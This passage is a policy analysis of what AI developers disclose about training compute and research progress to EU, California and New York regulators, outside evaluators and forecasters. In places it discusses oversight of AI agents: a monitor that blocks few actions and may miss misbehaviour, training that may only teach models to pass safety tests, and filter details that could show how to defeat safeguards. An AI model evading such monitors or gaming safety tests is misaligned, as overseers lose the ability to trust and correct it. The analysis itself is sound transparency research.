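Firms that build on the model receive their version of the file automatically, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs. A company adding a model to hospital software needs to know what inputs the model accepts, what uses the developer allows and roughly what data it learned from, but the total computation used in training would not help it. The public is entitled only to the separate summary of training data. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, encourages developers to consider publishing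 parts of the file but does not require them to.

The AI Office can check a developer's figures against one another. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and 600,000 chip-days on H100s. At their top 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the reported FLOP would mean a utilisation of 18 per cent. At the 35 per cent that DeepSeek achieved, the total would have been 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a failed run counted in the chip-days but not in the FLOP. But the AI Office would know to ask about the low utilisation, which it could not have calculated from the FLOP figure alone.

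A competitor could combine the same figures, so the AI Office has to guard the file more carefully than it would any single number in it. But because the files are confidential, outsiders have little way of judging how well the Commission checks them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also depends on a FLOP threshold, but developers don't have to report their models' FLOP counts to anyone. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its requirements apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Soon after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing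 threshold.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A company can meet all these requirements without disclosing anything about how it trained the model.

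Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

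*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

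The missing FLOP figure hardly matters for the largest models, since even the lowest estimate for GPT-6 Astra based on its chip count is above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It matters for a developer near that threshold, which could decide privately that the law does not apply to it. California could close this gap by requiring developers to state publicly whether each model passed 10<sup>26</sup> and to give the attorney general the exact total on request. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027, and has to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

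*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie guide to implementing California's SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be among the choices the state still faces. It also says the state should make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which may be the more urgent problem. SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe, so developers need not report many break-ins that hurt nobody. The state would learn more about risk from a fuller account of such an incident than from the total FLOP used in training.

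New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, combined with $100 million in computing costs. It required developers to publish their safety protocols but let them redact trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. Unlike SB 53, it let state officials see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. It also covered some cheaper models that developers had trained on a frontier model's answers. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law.

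### Why a FLOP total needs counting rules

FLOP totals generally leave out help from a stronger model, which New York addressed in its clause on models trained from other models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions. Otherwise, developers could move work into activities the rules exempt. The Commission's guidelines leave out the training of teacher models and any experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge.

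Suppose a company trains a large model that it never releases. It uses this model to generate text, then trains a smaller model for sale on that text. It also abandons two early versions.

| Activity | Computation (FLOP) | Commission's guidelines | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of the small model | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Count | Count |
| Writing the text, including text the company rejected | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Count | Count |
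| Training the large model | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Leave out | Count |
| Abandoned versions | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Leave out | Count |
| **Total for the small model** | | **7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>** | **3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |

The small model is below Europe's systemic-risk threshold by the Commission's count but three times above it by the other count. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a company in California might count only the final training run.

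The stricter approach sometimes gives the smaller total. If a company downloads an open model that someone else trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and trains it for another 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the Commission counts both amounts and gets 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. *Practical Principles* counts only the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, on the grounds that anyone can use the open model and that its history may be impossible to trace. It suggests an exception for models that the same developer released shortly before, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting the compute already spent on it.

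The two approaches also differ on whether to count safety training. *Practical Principles* would exempt training done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage such training. The Commission exempts safety tests but counts all computation that changes the model's parameters, which would include this training.

A regulator therefore needs to know what a total includes. *Practical Principles* proposes an itemised report, much like the table above, that auditors could check. With the separate amounts, a regulator could apply its own rule, compare companies that count differently and notice when a developer shifts work into an exempt category. The breakdown would also help near a threshold, because under the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a developer that reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may have used as much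 as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

An itemised report would reveal more to a competitor than a single total, because it would show how heavily the developer relied on a teacher model and synthetic text. The developer could give the breakdown to the regulator in confidence. Public readers need only the total and the name of the counting rule.

### What outside evaluators ask for

California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes one law that sets up voluntary, state-approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend by 16 November whether to make independent verification mandatory.

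*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what regulators and auditors would need. It sorts the information a developer could share with evaluators into three levels.

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer excluded; dual-use topics it included, such as virology; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Share of dual-use data, and how much got past the filters | Full proportions; how the developer selected, filtered and generated data; controlled searches of the data |
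| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and error rates of the filters | Direct use of the filters; data for training refusals; rules on staff access |

A fourth subject is how the developer deploys the model, including its standing instructions and the tools it can use. Charnock and colleagues don't ask for the model's computation, parameter count, learning rates or scaling-law constants. An evaluator can measure what a model does without knowing these details.

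The requests that would reveal the most about the training recipe are in the comprehensive level for training data, especially those for the procedures used to filter and generate text. Confidential inspection could meet these requests. The evaluator could read the procedures in a secure room at the company and search the data through a monitored system that returns answers without releasing the documents. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, access logs and non-disclosure agreements, which other industries already use.

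Filter thresholds and refusal data are sensitive because they could show a criminal how to get around a model's safeguards, though they would do little to help a competitor build a model. Inspection is suitable for these too, provided that evaluators can also try to defeat the filters, since they can't tell whether a filter works just by reading its threshold.

Charnock and colleagues combine information, model access and time into three packages. The first two include only minimal information about training data, and the researchers found no leading company that had given evaluators more. The second package, which they think leading companies could provide today, would let evaluators fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token.

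Access to a model's output probabilities can reveal part of its architecture, because researchers have used them to work out a model's internal dimensions. A developer that leaves its design out of the documents could still reveal some of it through the tests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. Both risks seem manageable, since the developer can limit and log what evaluators request.

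Time may limit evaluators more than secrecy does. The European code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is hardly enough time to use a full description of the training data.

### Whether evidence about risk should be public

If evaluators inspect everything in confidence, everyone else has to trust their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is a poor basis for managing the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' safety claims are still too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would resist control. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence, and wants the investigators to publish as much of it as they can.

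Cotra expects three groups to benefit. Developers could learn which safety practices work elsewhere, since legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Confidentiality is easiest to justify when the evidence is itself dangerous. A transcript of a biology test might contain useful facts about a pathogen, and a report on a safeguard might explain how to defeat it. Developers may also be more candid with a regulator if their competitors and opponents in court can't read what they write. Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods and much of its evidence but not its prompts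 or code.

Most of what Cotra wants published concerns test results and incidents rather than training, and gives a competitor little help in building a model. Publishing details of safety training is riskier, because Cotra wants enough detail for another company to reproduce it, and a developer may use much the same methods to make its model more capable. A short public description of each reward, with confidential inspection of the grader, could meet much of the need for detail.

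Cotra also points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on safety tests. To find out, they would need to know whether the training tasks resembled the tests. An evaluator could compare the two in confidence, then publish the answer and describe the method without releasing the tasks.

### What the public does not see

For a typical closed model, regulators can already obtain several details that the public cannot. Developers do not routinely share other details with any outsider.

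| Detail | Who outside the company can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Exact computation and how the developer estimated it | AI Office |
| Exact parameter count, amount of data and chip-days | AI Office |
| Training energy; reasons for the main design choices | AI Office and national authorities |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Exact data mixture and filtering procedures | Nobody |
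| Hyperparameters and scaling-law constants | Nobody |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and graders | Nobody, beyond a general description for European regulators |
| Results of failed experiments | Nobody |
| Share of the research that AI systems carry out | Nobody |

"Nobody" means that no standing duty in these laws covers the detail. The AI Office can still request further information when needed, and a developer can always show an evaluator more. The last row may change first, because Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

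## What forecasters need

Forecasters try to predict how capable AI will become and how soon, so that governments and the public know how long they have to prepare. They most want to know how much computation went into each leading model, because that would help explain why the models keep improving. Developers give the exact totals to the EU's AI Office in confidence, so forecasters can't see them.

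### More computation or better know-how

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) argues for publishing the information forecasters need. The article appeared on Our World in Data, a research website with ties to the University of Oxford. It attributes AI progress to computation and "know-how", meaning better ways to design and train models. Computation has physical limits. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and new factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. Governments can also restrict chip sales, and residents can oppose data centres.

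If most recent AI progress came from computation, shortages of computing power could slow it down. Know-how isn't limited in the same way, so if most progress came from know-how, models could keep improving quickly and leave governments little time to react.

Outsiders don't know which is true. The summary of *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about half of notable models have no computation estimate. No model on the article's timeline of leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough outside estimate. Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

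Know-how still depends partly on computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so a company that quadruples its labour without adding computation finds better methods only twice as fast. A chip shortage would therefore slow the search for better methods as well as the growth of training runs. Some methods, such as mixture-of-experts designs, also save more computation in larger runs, so the effects of know-how and computation can't be separated completely. An approximate split still gives forecasters a first estimate of how much progress would continue if training runs stopped growing.

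### One capability gain, worked through

Cotra describes a model's overall capability as "effective compute":

Effective computation = training computation × compute multiplier

Suppose a developer trained its old model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the model got 50 per cent of the questions right on a broad test. Its new model gets 83 per cent. By Mertens and colleagues' fit, the old methods would have needed about 100 times as much computation to reach that score. If the new model used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, computation supplied a factor of ten and know-how supplied the other ten. Because the factors multiply, their shares come from logarithms:

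Know-how's share = log(compute multiplier) / log(total gain)

Here that is 1/2, or 50 per cent. But suppose 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is only an outside estimate.

| True computation (FLOP) | Error in the estimate | Growth in computation | Compute multiplier | Know-how's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30 times too high | 0.33 | 300 | 124% |
| 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 times too high | 3.3 | 30 | 74% |
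| 10<sup>26</sup> | None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 times too low | 30 | 3.3 | 26% |
| 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 30 times too low | 300 | 0.33 | −24% |

In the top row, the developer used less computation than before, but better methods more than made up for it. In the bottom row, its methods got worse. A forecaster could dismiss both cases as unlikely for a company that was buying chips and hiring researchers, but an error by a factor of three is plausible. If training runs then stopped growing and know-how kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at three-quarters or one-quarter of its old pace, depending on the direction of the error.

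Errors matter less over longer periods. If effective computation had grown 10,000-fold, a threefold error would change the estimated share of that growth due to know-how by only 12 percentage points. Forecasters can therefore estimate this share more reliably for the past decade than for the past year, when the leading developers may have changed course.

### Whether FLOP totals would mislead

A commenter on Ritchie's summary objected that companies count FLOP differently and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new system.

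Counting rules matter, because including a teacher model and abandoned versions can quadruple a small model's total. In the example, that would move know-how's share by 30 points, which is still much better than a 30-fold error. A company that used one rule consistently and published it with the total would also give a fair picture of its own growth, unless it began relying much more on work the rule left out.

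The objection about chips is weaker. A training total is the number of arithmetic operations, whichever chip performed them, so a faster chip makes the run cheaper without changing the split. The exception is numerical precision, because the usual count treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal. A developer could resolve this by stating which format it used.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. It also found that since the first of those models came out that September, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the top score among models that don't reason. Some of reasoning models' success comes from the long chains of thought they write when people use them. If the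 new model in the example wrote ten times as much per answer as the old one, its training total would not include that extra computation, and the formula would count the benefit as know-how.

Forecasters need separate computation totals for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the computation used per answer for each test score. Even these figures would be imperfect, because the speed at which chips generate text depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, so a total that counts only arithmetic operations (FLOP) may understate how quickly developers can expand it.

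### One run or the whole research budget

The total computing used in a training run helps to explain why the resulting model is better than the last. It does little to help forecasters predict where the next improvement will come from, because researchers find better methods through experiments. Those experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Outsiders already have fair estimates of how much computing each company has. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing, $433 million in 2023, is quadrupling each year and that OpenAI's is tripling. But outsiders don't know how each company divides its computing among experiments, final runs and serving customers. If companies published that division as percentages, forecasters would learn more than they would from another company-wide total, and a competitor couldn't use it to work out the size of any one model.

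Allocation is also a promising thing to check. Anthropic calls computation "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### What companies have begun to publish

Companies have recently published more about how much of their research AI does. If AI can do the work of many researchers, know-how could improve much faster than hiring would allow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *When AI Builds AI* that outsiders rely almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for evidence of how much research AI is doing. Releases since September 2026 are more systematic but still voluntary.

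| What the company measured | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude leads | 26% in August, under 1% in February | How much faster the research goes |
| Anthropic: agents' actions that a monitor blocked | About 0.002% of more than a billion in August | Dangerous actions that the monitor missed |
| Anthropic: division of research computation, 13–20 July | About 6% for safety, 12% for AI-driven research | The amount of computation, and other weeks |
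| OpenAI: agents' working time | 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August | The value of the work |
| OpenAI: research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone | 46%, published in November | Longer tasks, and the choice of what to research |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced its three measures in September. To calculate the 26 per cent, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. These figures rely on Claude's assessment of its own contribution,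 though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

The oversight figure is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, which could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so most urgent.

The allocation figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs much less computation than training a leading model, so 6 per cent is a poor measure of its overall safety effort. A forecaster could learn more from how the percentage changes over time.

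OpenAI's figures for August come from *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. But in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than the year before, so a forecaster can't tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

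OpenAI also reveals a little about how it allocates chips. After it restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent within a week. Chips for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had roughly a quarter of the total beforehand. That week may not have been typical, because OpenAI had already restricted reinforcement learning in July. Rivals can't use the figures to learn how OpenAI trains Astra, but forecasters still don't know how many chips were involved.

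OpenAI published more measures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), including lines of code changed and its own version of Epoch AI's index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. An average across tasks this different could rise while the hardest one still delayed the research.

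### Loss without computation

In November OpenAI also published the pre-training loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI had proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could monitor their models well enough. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

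These curves are much more than either company used to disclose, but they aren't enough to answer Our World in Data's question. Loss would fall faster whether OpenAI had started much larger runs or found better methods or data. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, so training on more code could have lowered it too. As Kaplan points out, pre-training loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

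Adding each model's computation would help forecasters distinguish the effects of larger runs from those of better methods. It would also help rivals somewhat more than it would have before November, because they could estimate how quickly OpenAI's methods were improving. Rivals still couldn't compare their own models directly, since they don't have OpenAI's code, and they wouldn't learn what the methods were.

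### What outside investigators concluded

METR has come closest to measuring the split at a leading company. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

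Readers can't repeat the most important part of this work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern may justify withholding methods or detailed results, but it is a weaker reason to withhold totals.

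The missing split between computation and know-how also affects what others infer from METR's result. Suppose total progress doubles while computation keeps growing at the same rate. Know-how must then improve 2.3 times as fast as before if it had supplied three-quarters of the earlier progress, or five times as fast if it had supplied a quarter. In Cotra's model, researchers' work must speed up by the square of those figures, which is about 5 times in the first case and 25 in the second. Cotra estimates that the required speedup is around 10 times, allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

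Asking researchers how much faster they work doesn't settle how much AI speeds up progress. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Even with a reliable survey, people disagree about how much a given staff speed-up would accelerate progress. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold staff speed-up and estimated that doubling its progress would take about ten times that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

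### Which recipe details would help, and how precise they must be

Forecasters could use a scaling-law fit's estimate of how much the loss falls when computation rises tenfold and the methods stay the same. With it, they could convert a fall in loss into effective computation. A developer could also publish the compute multiplier, such as by stating that this year's methods need a fifth of the computation that last year's did. This is more sensitive than a FLOP total because rivals would learn how far behind they were and might look harder for the improvements. But forecasters need only the size of the improvement, since the data mixture, learning rates and graders behind it would add little to most forecasts.

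A rounded total would be enough for forecasters. If the developer in the example reported 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, to one significant figure, the share due to know-how would lie between 41 and 51 per cent. If it reported only a range of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the share could be anything from zero to 50 per cent.

Delay hurts forecasters more. With a one-year delay, they would now have figures only up to December 2025. The period in which METR found faster progress began two months before that, and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster two months after it. With a three-month delay, forecasters would still see most of the change, and competitors would get slightly older news.

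Figures that developers publish only when they release a model would also leave out the models they use internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models were included. A developer could count such models without announcing them by publishing, each quarter, one rounded total of the computation used in all its large training runs. Forecasters couldn't match that total to a particular model's test scores, but they could see whether training computation was growing faster than before.
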